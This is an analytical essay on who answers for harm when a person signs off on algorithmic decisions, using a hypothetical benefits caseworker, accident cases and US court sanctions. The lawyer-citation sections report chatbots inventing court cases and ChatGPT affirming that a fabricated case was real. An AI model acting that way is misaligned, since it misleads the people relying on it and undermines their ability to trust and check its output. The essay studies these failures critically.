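# Responsibility without control: human sign-off on algorithmic decisions

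## What lies behind a human sign-off

In human sign-off, a computer system proposes a decision and a person approves it before it takes effect. For example, a caseworker confirms that a benefits claim looks fraudulent, a medical director signs a denial of care, or a radiologist signs a report after software has marked the scan. The final reviewer is the person who makes the last visible decision, by approving, rejecting or changing the system's output. The sign-off is that person's recorded approval, which puts the output into effect. When a wrong output harms someone, the final reviewer's name is on the record, though much of the outcome may have depended on people who are not named there. Philosophers, lawyers and researchers on human oversight disagree about which of these people should answer for the harm.

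The worry behind human sign-off is older than modern AI. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, a post by the philosopher Trystan Goetze on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, starts from a slide in a 1979 IBM presentation, according to which computers must not make management decisions because "a computer can never be held accountable". Unlike a computer, a person who decides badly can give reasons, hear a challenge and take a punishment. Having a person sign off seems to restore accountability, but whether it does depends on how much that person can still decide.

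### Five choices before the caseworker's

In a hypothetical benefits office that pays income support, a model scores each claim for suspected fraud. High-scoring claims are flagged for a caseworker, who confirms or rejects each flag. If she confirms one, the payments stop. One claimant cleans offices for several employers, and her hours change from week to week. She reports her earnings correctly, but one employer submits its payroll records late, so her report doesn't match the official records. The model gives her claim a high score, the caseworker confirms the flag, and the claimant loses her income support.

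The file contains one human act, the caseworker's confirmation. But other people had already made at least five choices that affected the result, about the model, its data, the threshold for a flag, the workflow and the rules for overriding. These are upstream choices, which people make before a case reaches the final reviewer. The developer, the organisation that builds the system, makes some of them. The deployer, here the benefits office, makes others. It is the organisation that uses the system in its own decisions, and it usually employs the final reviewer.

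First, the developer's engineers design the model, choosing what it predicts and which past cases it learns from. Because nobody has a clean record of who committed fraud, the model learns from the office's record of whom its investigators accused. It will therefore score claimants by their resemblance to people the office pursued before. Goetze notes that bias in such systems often arises this way, from historical data that biased human decisions produced. The caseworker can disagree with a score, but she cannot change what it measures. If the design treats a late payroll record and a concealed job alike, she sees the same flag for both. The engineers will probably never meet the cleaner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) observes that designers settle in advance how an automated system will decide and rarely see the effects on the people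 concerned.

Legislators, the office's lawyers and the agencies that share records with it decide which data the system may use, and the developer then includes some of the permitted fields. Nothing outside those fields affects the score. In Goetze's example, a human loan adviser can learn that an applicant is a student and look up a special offer, but a system with no field for student status cannot take it into account. The benefits system's inputs include the payroll records but not the employer's habit of filing late. The same data rules may bar the caseworker from opening the claimant's bank statements, which would clear the matter up at once.

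The threshold is the score above which the system flags a case. Managers at the office set it or accept the developer's value. Lowering it catches more fraud but also flags more honest claimants, so whoever sets it has to choose between missing fraud and flagging honest people. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), describes a lung cancer detection system whose makers accepted more false alarms to make missed cancers very unlikely, a choice he thinks correct. The caseworker has to work with a similar choice that others have made. She can reject individual flags, but she has no say in how many honest people are in her queue, and she never sees the claims that scored below the threshold.

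Managers and the designers of the software's screens also arrange the reviewer's working day. They decide how many flags she must clear, whether she sees the score before or after the claimant's own statement, and whether she may telephone the claimant. Confirming a flag may take one click, while rejecting it requires filling in a form. These arrangements take away time and attention, which she needs to review anything, though no rule book lists them among her powers.

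An override is a decision by the final reviewer that differs from the system's output. The office's management writes the rules for overrides, perhaps on legal advice. If a rejection needs a written justification and a supervisor's consent, while a confirmation needs neither, the caseworker keeps the formal power to reject, but each rejection takes her extra work. If the office also counts her rejections in her appraisal, she has another reason to avoid them.

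An office may have good reasons for each of these choices, such as complying with privacy law or sorting more claims than its staff can handle. The choices also don't determine what the caseworker does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that technology shapes human action without determining it, since people still choose how to use it. She could have set the flag aside and called the employer. Based on the file, one could therefore blame her and several other people, and the word "responsible" is too broad to distinguish among them.

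### Four senses of responsibility

A person may have caused an outcome, deserve blame for it, have to answer for it, or be liable for it. If the caseworker had rejected the flag, the payments would have continued, so her confirmation was one cause of the loss. But if she read the whole file, every document in it supported the flag, and the office handles complaints and pays compensation centrally, then she is not to blame for the loss, does not have to answer for it, and is not liable for it.

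*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) adopts the philosopher Joel Feinberg's definition of blame, under which people deserve blame for harms they caused through faulty action. Causing a harm is therefore necessary for blame but not sufficient, and many people cause harm without deserving blame. A caseworker who causes harm by confirming flags without opening the files does deserve it. She may still not have to explain her decisions or pay compensation, if her office forbids her to speak to claimants and the law makes her employer liable.

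Answerability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to those it affects, whether or not one is to blame for it. Cooper and colleagues draw on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who treats accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, and the forum may question it, judge it and sometimes impose sanctions. The actor may have to answer for a decision someone else made. Suppose a colleague confirmed the flag on the cleaner and then left, and the caseworker takes over the file when the cleaner appeals. The caseworker has to explain a decision that she did not make and might never have made.

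Liability is the legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty for a harm. A legislature could attach it to almost anyone. For instance, it could make the caseworker registered for a district repay every wrongful stop there, even if someone else confirmed it and she had no part in the harm. This rule would be odd for caseworkers, but the law can make manufacturers of hazardous materials pay for harm even when they did nothing wrong. Goetze recalls that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed the same for software developers in the 1990s.

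Scholars disagree about how closely the duty to answer for a decision should depend on having contributed to it. Goetze compares people who build or use a decision system to the parents of a misbehaving child, who should apologise, explain and repair the damage even though nobody blames them as if they had done it themselves. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2014) argues for a tighter link, because organisations treat individuals unfairly and weaken the incentive to act well when the people who have to answer are not the people who contributed. Both accounts would hold the manager who set the threshold answerable. They seem to disagree about the caseworker who inherited the file, who would have some damage to repair on Goetze's account but would be the wrong person to hold answerable on Thompson's.

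### Control and knowledge

Most of the argument about final reviewers concerns blame, and philosophers usually set two conditions for it. A person must have had control over what she did and been in a position to know what she was doing. Oxford University Press' *The problem of many hands*, a teaching page on engineering ethics, traces both conditions to Aristotle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three because it splits control into a causal connection with the outcome and the freedom to act otherwise.

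Matthias describes control as the ability to form a decision freely and to select from a suitable set of alternatives. For that, the caseworker needs not only a reject button but also the authority to use it, enough time to reach her own view, and some assurance that rejecting the flag will keep the payments going and that she won't lose her job over it.

To meet the knowledge condition, the person signing off must have had the relevant facts or been reasonably able to find them. These include the fact that payroll records arrive late, what the score measures, and roughly how often flags are false. She does not need to understand the mathematics. Even so, people who sign off can fall far short of this condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions American judges who used risk scores in sentencing without fully understanding how the software calculated them, partly because the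 algorithm was proprietary. Such a judge cannot easily tell when to distrust the score.

But ignorance is not always an excuse. Thompson argues that some patterns of fault are so common in organisations that any competent official should anticipate them, even without foreseeing the particular mistake. A caseworker who has seen late payroll records before, and confirms the flag without checking for one, cannot excuse herself by saying that nobody warned her. By the same standard, a manager who knew about the late records and left the system unchanged is also at fault.

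Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how people in a reviewer's position feel when they have fewer options. Their 274 participants supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen always listed six possible actions, but a support system let participants select six, four, two or one of them, depending on their group. Participants could also reject all the options but rarely did. In the last emergency every action led to a crash, so everyone experienced a failure. People with a single option felt less responsible than the rest and reported less knowledge and a weaker causal link to the crash. The researchers found no significant difference between having two options and having six.

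The experiment measured feelings of responsibility, which can be mistaken, among volunteers who had no real drone at stake. It suggests that people notice when a choice has become nominal, and the researchers warn designers against "pseudo-choices" that let a person click something but not improve the result. However, the single-option group made the best decisions, because the simulated support system was accurate and left only the right action open. This complicates the case for giving reviewers more freedom, since an organisation with a good enough system may get better results by taking away the control that blame depends on.

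### Many hands and the responsibility gap

Each person who had a part in stopping the cleaner's payments meets the two conditions only in part, with a little control and a little knowledge. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute in so many ways to the decisions of a modern state that it is hard to assign moral responsibility to any of them. People usually respond by holding the superior responsible because of rank, or the whole organisation. Thompson thought that both responses distort the idea of responsibility, and preferred to ask what each official caused and willed, and then to examine the excuses.

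His later essay applies that method by describing the harm more narrowly, which makes the people responsible easier to find. No single person caused all the environmental damage of a great oil spill, but particular people failed to take the usual safety precautions at the well. Similarly, no single person at the benefits office made its fraud policy unfair, but somebody decided not to check whether employers had filed on time. Thompson concedes, however, that even after an inquiry has given every contributor a proper share of the blame, those shares may not account for the whole disaster.

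Cooper and colleagues, who include Nissenbaum, restate the argument of her 1996 essay that computerised societies create four barriers to accountability. Systems are the work of "many hands", which makes it hard to tell who caused a harm. Talk of "bugs" makes faulty work look unavoidable. People blame the computer, which cannot answer for the harm, and software companies own their products while disclaiming liability for them. Nissenbaum feared that nobody would step forward after a harm, either because they were honestly puzzled or because they wanted to escape the consequences.

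A standard case is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses over two years in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists software errors, poor testing, inflated claims of reliability, a bad interface and weak follow-up of accident reports among the causes. One operator testified that she had grown used to the machine's many cryptic error messages, most of which didn't concern patient safety. She tended to ignore them and so missed an overdose. Much like the caseworker, she acted at the end of a series of other people's decisions, and the analysts who reconstructed the accidents found it hard to blame any single person.

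The responsibility gap arises differently, from machines that keep learning in use. Matthias argues that with an ordinary machine, responsibility follows control. The operator knows from the manual what the machine will do, and accepts responsibility for the results by running it accordingly. If the machine departs from its specification, the manufacturer is responsible. Matthias's example of a learning machine is an imagined lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift's program had changed since delivery, and a system that learns by trial and error will always make some errors. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible under the traditional rules, since nobody has enough control over such behaviour.

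A many-hands case has too many contributors, several of whom may partly meet the conditions for blame, while a responsibility gap has no fitting candidate. A perfect record of who did what would help a good deal in an ordinary many-hands case, but it would not close a gap, because it would list only people who lacked control. The cleaner's case looks like many hands, because the data rules, the threshold and the hurried review each trace back to someone. It would come closer to a gap if the model kept retraining itself on the caseworkers' confirmations and began to flag cleaners for reasons nobody could have foreseen.

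There might still be no responsibility gap, since someone chose to deploy a model that changes in use. Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts run by such a model without a proper warning. A more doubtful post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre suggests that a justified decision to run a risk, made without negligence or recklessness, may not be enough to make someone morally responsible for a bad outcome. On that reasoning, a gap arises only when the people who deployed the system had good grounds to do so, and a manager who bought it carelessly can still be blamed in the ordinary way.

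Matthias also considered human sign-off as a remedy and dismissed it in a footnote. He writes that the "trivial solution" for the cancer detector would be to have an expert verify each diagnosis and assume the responsibility. He rejects it because the machine is meant for places that have no expert, and would be unnecessary if an expert were always there. That objection doesn't apply to the benefits office, which keeps a caseworker beside the model so that she can process more claims. He gives a better reason for doubt in his conclusion, that a person cannot supervise a machine that has better information than she has or works too fast for her to follow. A caseworker who sees less information than the model used and has too little time to check its output can sign off on it without supervising the model.

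There are four views on who should answer for the cleaner's lost income. Defenders of individual responsibility say the caseworker should, because she had the authority to reject the flag but signed off on it. Critics of the sign-off reply that her signature hides decisions other people made and turns her into what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system she had little control over. Advocates of meaningful human control say it is fair to hold her responsible only if the office gave her the knowledge and power to change the result. Advocates of institutional responsibility say the office and the developer should answer regardless of what the caseworker did, because they made the earlier choices and can compensate the cleaner and change the system.

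## The view that the person who signs should answer

Defenders of individual responsibility accept that other people built the model and set the threshold, but they still hold the caseworker responsible for the cleaner's lost income because the payments stopped only when she confirmed the flag. Ng and Ng, a retired chief executive and his son, take this view in a 2026 newspaper column. Professional work used to have a preparer and a reviewer, and the reviewer could ask the preparer where a figure came from. When AI prepares the work, they write, no accountable person fills the preparer's role, and "accountability for the conclusion remains with the person who accepts it".

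People who hold that the signer should answer for a decision also expect her to examine the evidence and assumptions closely enough to make the judgment her own. They don't defend quick approvals, because in their view a reviewer who looks only at the output cannot tell what went into it.

### Four arguments

One argument is that the cleaner, who wants to know why her income stopped, deserves reasons from someone who can take responsibility for them. A computer cannot, and Ng and Ng add that an AI system's account of its own output is just more output, which may not match how it reached the result. The caseworker approved this particular decision, so she should explain it. Susienka defends the moral premise in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), arguing that someone facing a life sentence, or the refusal of a life-saving treatment, deserves a decision from a person who appreciates what it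 means for that life. She argues that passing on a machine's conclusion isn't enough, even if the conclusion is correct.

The argument also assumes that the caseworker knows the reasons. If she knows only that the score was high, that is all she can tell the cleaner. Susienka herself doubts that adding a person who can override the algorithm would meet her demand, because pressure to conform makes overrides unlikely.

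A second argument is that the signer has the last chance to prevent the harm. The harm happens only if she signs, and she can refuse with little sacrifice. Anyone who can prevent a serious harm that easily ought to do so, however the error arose. A pharmacist who sees a tenfold overdose on a prescription cannot hand over the pills and blame the doctor. But the last person in the process may not be the best placed to prevent the harm. A manager who knew about the late payroll records could have prevented many wrongful stops with a single change to the system. The caseworker's duty doesn't release the manager from his own.

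Making signers personally answerable is also supposed to make them check. Checking takes effort, and people make less of it when someone else suffers for their mistakes. A penalty makes the signer, who decides how carefully to look, suffer for them too. The US Supreme Court reasoned this way in 1990, when it said that the rule making lawyers answer for the papers they sign gives them an incentive to "stop, think and investigate". How far people who review AI output respond to such incentives is an empirical question, and the effect also depends on which mistakes are punished. A caseworker who gets into trouble only for clearing a fraudster will confirm more flags, including false ones.

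The last argument is that naming one person in advance removes the excuse people have when they share a duty to check, which is that each can assume another has done it. Susienka warns that moral responsibility may then become so diffuse that nobody admits to having it. Kiener (2023), in *Moral Responsibility, AI, and Complex Collectives*, also finds this problem of many hands in the development and use of AI.

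Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes an Illinois case from December 2025. A partner in a firm of about 440 lawyers used ChatGPT to draft part of a brief, and it invented a case. She knew that other partners would review her work. The lead lawyer did review it, but he didn't consider checking the cases part of his final review. If the firm had named one of them to check citations, neither could have relied on the other. But the court fined the firm $50,000 and one lawyer $10,000, so it did not treat the failure as mainly one person's.

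### Lawyers who file fabricated citations

Courts apply the view most openly to lawyers. Chatbots sometimes cite court decisions that do not exist, giving plausible names and page numbers. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, lawyers who sign or file a paper certify that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe existing law supports its legal claims or that they have a serious argument for changing the law.

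*Mata v. Avianca* (2023), an airline passenger's suit over a knee injury, made the problem famous. According to Judge Castel's opinion, the lawyer Steven Schwartz wrote a brief with ChatGPT but could not file it because he was not admitted to practise in that federal court. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed it instead. LoDuca checked the grammar and "flow" but read none of the cited cases, because he trusted Schwartz, with whom he had worked for more than 25 years. Six of the cited decisions did not exist. When the court ordered LoDuca to produce the cases, Schwartz drafted an affidavit, which LoDuca also signed.

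Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but wrote that existing rules give lawyers a "gatekeeping role". He said a poor inquiry may only be unreasonable, but treated making no inquiry at all as bad faith. Both lawyers had also misled the court, and he said the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the error early. LoDuca's signature was enough to make him responsible, but Castel imposed the $5,000 penalty jointly on him, their firm and Schwartz, who had not signed the brief.

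By 2026 judges had little patience with lawyers who claimed not to know the risk, and they also penalised people who had never used the AI tool. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, decided in June 2026, out-of-state lawyers on both sides had filed briefs with invented cases. Each side had a local counsel, a lawyer licensed in the state who sponsors an outsider's appearance in court. One had discussed the drafts without checking the citations. The other had not known that the briefs were being filed, but he had let his colleague add his signature to earlier papers he had not read. Neither local counsel had used AI, and both accepted responsibility. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Nonexistent Case Citations on Both Sides* (2026), the judge called the case a prime example of the risk of serving as a "rubberstamp". She fined the local counsel $1,000 each and removed them from the case, and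 fined the lawyers who drafted the briefs $2,500 and $3,500.

Sanctions can go much further. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a lawyer filed three papers with false citations, two of them after the court had challenged the first. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that the judge entered a default judgment against his client in February 2026 and ordered $38,877.59 in fees and costs in October. The default judgment meant that the client, who had not signed the briefs, lost the case. Courts do not always penalise the lawyer's firm. *Richards Layton Atty Fined For AI Gaffe, Firm Not Sanctioned* (Krebs, 2026) reports that a Delaware judge fined a lawyer $2,500 in November 2026 for an unverified brief but declined to penalise his firm. Some courts are also writing the duty to check citations into their rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026)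 cites a new rule in one southern state requiring filings to include verification that the cited authorities exist.

These penalties have not stopped the problem. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions about such filings. It held about 712 at the end of 2025, about 90 per cent of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal software vendor that took the figure from the database's website. This growth seems to count against the argument that exposure makes people check, but it doesn't refute it. The database counts cases that courts noticed, including those of people without lawyers, and nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings were correct. The number might also have grown faster without sanctions.

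### Doctors who rely on AI

The Federation of State Medical Boards is the association of the boards that license and discipline doctors in the United States. Its *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) calls the physician "ultimately responsible" for the use of AI and accountable for any harm, with scrutiny rising as a tool comes closer to practising medicine.

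The Federation expects a doctor who follows an AI recommendation to be able to say why, and one who departs from it to document why and be ready to defend the choice if the patient does badly. Following a recommendation without a reason may fall below the standard of care even if the patient recovers. This is close to the argument from explanation, which holds that the patient should be able to get an account from the doctor, not only a good result. The Federation does not want boards to ban tools whose algorithms are too complex for anyone to follow, but it still expects the doctor to offer a "reasonable interpretation" of how the tool reached its output and to explain why following or ignoring it met the standard of care.

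The Federation says that once physicians choose to use AI, they accept responsibility for responding to it appropriately. Many doctors don't make that choice, but Payne (2024), in *Medical Board Group Keeps AI Liability Focus On Doctors*, reads the guidance as holding them responsible even when a hospital or other employer supplies the tool. The New Mexico Medical Board's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2024) also sets expectations for its licensees "regardless of who introduces AI into the practice". On this view, a doctor whose hospital has built AI into its records system is responsible because she holds a licence, whether or not she wanted the tool.

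The Federation also has an institutional reason to emphasize doctors. It acknowledges that state boards regulate only licensed physicians and have no direct power over the technology. It recommends that hospitals and insurers train doctors, report to them on each tool's performance and review the tools regularly, and that developers build tools that boards can audit, but a board can discipline only the doctor. The Federation's statement is therefore good evidence of what doctors should expect from their regulator, and weaker evidence that only doctors ought to answer. Malpractice juries make a separate judgment, which researchers have studied in mock trials of radiologists.

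In May 2026 the Federation of State Medical Boards (2026) announced a workgroup to draft recommendations or model guidelines, especially for AI tools that perform clinical functions with little or no direct physician supervision. If no doctor reviews an output, the rule that the signer is responsible applies to no one.

### Taking responsibility without being at fault

LoDuca is an easy case for this view because he did not check what he signed. The caseworker is a harder case if she read the whole file and found nothing in it against the flag. She isn't to blame then, but some philosophers think she may still have to answer for the decision.

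Kiener (2024), in "AI and responsibility: no gap, but abundance", starts from an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Williams used the case to illustrate "agent-regret", which is sorrow joined to the wish that one's own actions had not contributed to the harm. Kiener takes it as a prime example of what he calls strict moral answerability. "Strict" has the same sense as in strict liability, which needs no proof of fault. Most people would find it strange if the driver said that he had obeyed the speed limit and then drove on. Though he did nothing wrong, he owes the parents some response that a passer-by does not. On this reasoning, the caseworker might owe the cleaner an explanation and help in reversing the decision.

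The lorry driver becomes answerable whether he likes it or not. Kiener (2025) also develops an account of "taking responsibility" as a possible normative power, an ability to change people's obligations by a deliberate act such as promising or consenting. A person who promises to water a neighbour's plants acquires a duty she did not have before. Similarly, a person might take on a duty to answer for an AI system's errors, even if she would otherwise have had none. If this power exists, a sign-off could be one way of using it, and the person who signed would be answerable without anyone having to pretend that she had controlled the model.

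This view is attractive for a senior doctor who knows a screening tool's error rate and agrees to take responsibility for its results. It works less well for the caseworker. A promise isn't normally binding if it was made under threat or by someone who didn't know what she was promising, and a power to take responsibility would presumably have similar limits. If confirming flags is simply part of the caseworker's job, and nobody has told her how often they are wrong, her click is poor evidence that she has accepted responsibility. The conditions of knowledge and control then apply to the acceptance itself. She need not have controlled the model, but she must have known what she was accepting and been free to decline.

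Lawyers sometimes take responsibility for work that others did. In *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, Keckley (2026) reports a Delaware case in which the local counsel received a brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. The judge found that he and two other lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct, but imposed $3,000 sanctions only on the other two. The case shows that a court can hold someone answerable without penalising him as heavily as those who caused the errors.

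Strict answerability also doesn't single out the signer. The manager who set the threshold and the engineers who chose the training data contributed to the cleaner's loss too, and might owe her an answer on the same grounds. The "abundance" in Kiener's title fits this case better than the idea of one person who answers for everyone.

### Checking a citation and checking a score

The citation cases make the view look stronger than it is in general, because a citation is unusually easy to check. A lawyer can search a database that doesn't depend on the chatbot and usually find out within a minute or two whether the case exists. Schwartz knew of free websites that would do this. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) reports that in *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer claimed that she checked her citations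 by hand. The judge did not believe her, because a manual check would have "instantly shown" that they were fake or inaccurate.

The check has to be independent of the tool that made the error. Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether one of its invented cases was real, and it said it was. The *Flycatcher* lawyer put his brief through three rounds of AI review, and 14 of its 60 cases were still fictitious. A Louisiana lawyer whose clerk had caught false quotations asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result unread, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Specialised research tools are not a safe substitute either. A 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited by UNC Law Library, found error rates of 17 to 33 per cent in legal tools that retrieve documents before answering.

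Even for lawyers, some checks take more work than others. A lawyer has to read a real case to find out whether it supports the argument, and checking citations won't reveal an important case that the tool left out. But the material is public, and a trained lawyer can read it.

The caseworker has no such database for a fraud score. Suppose the cleaner's score means that 80 out of 100 claims like hers turn out to be fraudulent. If the cleaner is honest, she may be one of the other 20, and the score could still be accurate for the group, so no single case can show that it is wrong. The office or the developer could test it by comparing many scores with what happened. The caseworker cannot do that, but she can check the facts behind this claim by telephoning the employer, if the office lets her. That would have saved the cleaner's payments, but if the caseworker investigated every flag this way,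 the office would lose much of the time the model was meant to save.

A judge who uses a score for the risk of reoffending is worse off, because she cannot check the prediction when she makes her decision. Susienka discusses COMPAS, a program that gives such scores to American defendants. It wrongly rated Black people as high risk more often, and wrongly rated white people as low risk more often, though its owner disputes many of the criticisms. This pattern appears only across a large number of cases, so a conscientious judge could review every score put before her, one defendant at a time, and never see it.

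Medicine has cases of both kinds. A radiologist can look at the scan herself before she accepts the software's mark on it. When software predicts that a patient will deteriorate next week, a doctor can examine the patient today, but the examination tells her only part of what she needs to know. The radiologist will find it much easier to give the "reasonable interpretation" that the Federation expects.

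The argument for holding the signer responsible therefore succeeds when she has an independent way to check, enough time to use it, and the authority to refuse. LoDuca had all three. Time matters as much as access, and lawyers have more control over it than caseworkers with daily quotas, who usually have nobody to grant them an extension. In *Bunce v. Visual Technology Innovations*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer said he had rushed a filing because a deadline was close. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *It Will Be Your Name and License on the Line, Not Chatgpt's* (2026), Judge Kai Scott replied that he could have asked for an extension, which the court would readily have granted.

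If one of the three conditions is missing, the signer may still have a smaller duty. A caseworker who cannot check flags can tell her manager so, and if she keeps quiet about it for a year she deserves some criticism. But she deserves it for her silence, not for missing the error in the cleaner's file, which she could not have caught.

### The employee who may lose her job

One objection to this view is that an employee may have formal authority to refuse but be unable to use it safely. A junior employee who won't sign may lose her job, and her employer may then find someone who will, in which case her refusal hasn't helped the person affected by the decision. On this objection, a choice between signing and unemployment doesn't give her the kind of control that makes someone responsible.

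*Lexos Media v. Overstock*, a patent case in Kansas, comes close to this situation. According to the National Law Review's *Judge Issues Public Admonition + $12,000 Sanctions for Hallucinations*, a lawyer under personal strain used ChatGPT for the first time and never checked the citations. Two of his partners signed without reading, and the local counsel reviewed the work briefly. An associate also signed after reading one of the documents and making a few changes, but nobody had assigned him to check the cases. In February 2026 Judge Julie Robinson held that all five had broken Rule 11, since a lawyer cannot delegate the duty to check. She fined the author $5,000, the partners $3,000 each and the local counsel $1,000. She admonished the associate, the most junior of them, but did not fine him. According to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *Kansas judge fines attorneys over AI-generated court brief*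 (2026), she said his supervisors had put him in a difficult position, because they neither expected nor told him to check the work.

Defenders of the view reply that professional duty includes refusal. A court relies on a lawyer's signature, and a patient on a doctor's, because the signer is supposed to withhold it when something is wrong, whatever the employer wants. If professionals signed whenever a superior pressed them to, nobody could rely on their signatures. Robinson's decision fits this reply, since she found that the associate had broken the rule, but she placed the financial penalties on the people with more power. Castel also discussed an earlier case in which a judge declined to sanction an associate who had innocently relied on false information from a client and partners. Everyone who signs may have the same duty to refuse, but the blame for failing to do so depends on what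 the person knew and who was pressing her.

The reply is fairly convincing for lawyers and doctors, who accept these duties in exchange for a licence and can cite their profession's rules when an employer pressures them. The caseworker may have no licence, no professional body and no rule that puts the claimant's interests above her manager's instructions. The reply holds for her only if the office protects staff who refuse to confirm a flag they cannot check.

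## The view that the sign-off hides other people's decisions

The caseworker's name is the only one on the cleaner's file, so a complaint or an internal inquiry will probably focus first on her and may go no further. Critics of human sign-off see this as a defect in the practice itself. They agree that somebody should answer for a bad decision, but they object that placing a person at the end of an automated process draws questions away from the people who made the earlier choices.

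Four accounts published between 2019 and 2021 develop this criticism. They cover how operators are blamed after accidents, how certain legal rules stop applying when a human takes part, how the public misunderstands who decides, and how organisations avoid explaining themselves.

### How the nearest person comes to take the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes its title from the part of a car that crushes in a collision to protect the driver. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the human operator can take the moral and legal impact of a failure, which protects "the integrity of the technological system" instead of the person. People continue to see the machine as sound and the operator as its faulty part.

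Elish develops the idea from two accidents. In March 1979, maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania were clearing a clogged pipe when they accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve opened and jammed, and water drained out of the cooling system. A backup supply didn't work because someone had left its valves closed after a routine test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators also had to infer the amount of water from a tank that stayed full, so they concluded that there was too much and turned off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted.

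Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But managers had ignored earlier trouble with the plant's filters and had told staff to test the valves in a way that saved time and money. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission later described systemic problems at the plant, but also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

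Her other case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand. One of them pulled the nose up, which is the wrong response to a stall. The aircraft's design added to the confusion, because neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with the controls. The stall warning also stopped when the nose was extremely high, because the computer treated the reading as invalid, and it sounded again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Airbus knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but this aircraft still had the old ones. American news coverage focused on the pilots.

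Elish traces part of the explanation to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Certification doesn't cover the handover itself, although decades of research show that people are bad at stepping into an emergency at the last minute. Because the autopilot had met its standard, the failure could only be attributed to the pilots. A benefits office can get the same result by describing its model as a tool that only makes recommendations. A false flag then doesn't count as a failure of the model, because a caseworker was supposed to catch it.

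Not every automated system has a moral crumple zone. After the Therac-25 radiation overdoses, the manufacturer took the blame. Elish notes that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already pointed to the manufacturer. She also notes that the operator had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned. She expects crumple zones to form mostly right after a well-publicised accident. She chose her two cases to illustrate the pattern, so they cannot show how common it is. Experiments in which people assign blame are a better test.

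### How a rubber stamp changes the rules

Elish writes about public perceptions, not legal liability. Wagner (2019) addresses the law in *Liable, but Not in Control?*. Some legal safeguards, including some in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, cover only fully automated decisions, so they may no longer apply if a person takes part. An organisation could therefore escape them by hiring someone to approve whatever the system proposes. Wagner calls it quasi-automation when a human only rubber-stamps the result of an otherwise automated process.

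One of Wagner's examples is the police search at a border. Software combines airline passenger records with other data, such as social media data bought from private companies, and estimates how likely each traveller is to belong to a certain group of criminals. Officers choose the probability above which they will check someone. In theory they can ignore a recommendation, but Wagner thinks it very unlikely that they do. He cites a figure from Frontex, the EU border agency, that a guard has 12 seconds on average to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. Police forces also use the searches to test the software, so they learn something even from a search that finds nothing. The officer is personally liable for a mistaken search, but Wagner knew of no framework for holding the software's developers liable for its errors.

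The evidence about the officers' behaviour is thin. The 12-second figure is for border checks in general, and Wagner's claim that officers follow every lead rests partly on conversations with people who knew the field. Officers who choose the threshold and help to refine the software also have more influence than the caseworker does. But Wagner's point about liability doesn't depend on how fast officers work. The law he describes treats a decision as made by either a human or a machine, even though both contributed, and the inquiry ends once a human is found. Blaming the officer then leaves the software unchanged, so it can recommend the same mistaken search to a colleague.

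Wagner wants lawmakers to extend the rules on full automation to quasi-automated decisions. His criteria for recognising these decisions include how much time and information the reviewer has. Employers could then no longer avoid the rules by adding a reviewer who cannot properly assess the decisions.

### Being involved and seeming to be involved

The cleaner has a problem even if no law changes, because she cannot tell from outside whether the caseworker decided anything. In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) ask separately whether a person has meaningful influence over a particular case and whether a person appears to have it, which gives four combinations.

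| | A person has real influence | No person has real influence |
|---|---|---|
| **A person appears to have influence** | Manifest humanity: a doctor makes a diagnosis with the help of a scan | Skeuomorphic humanity: a clerk announces a decision she cannot change |
| **No person appears to have influence** | Faux automation: hidden workers type up receipts for a supposedly automatic app | Full automation: a machine draws lottery numbers |

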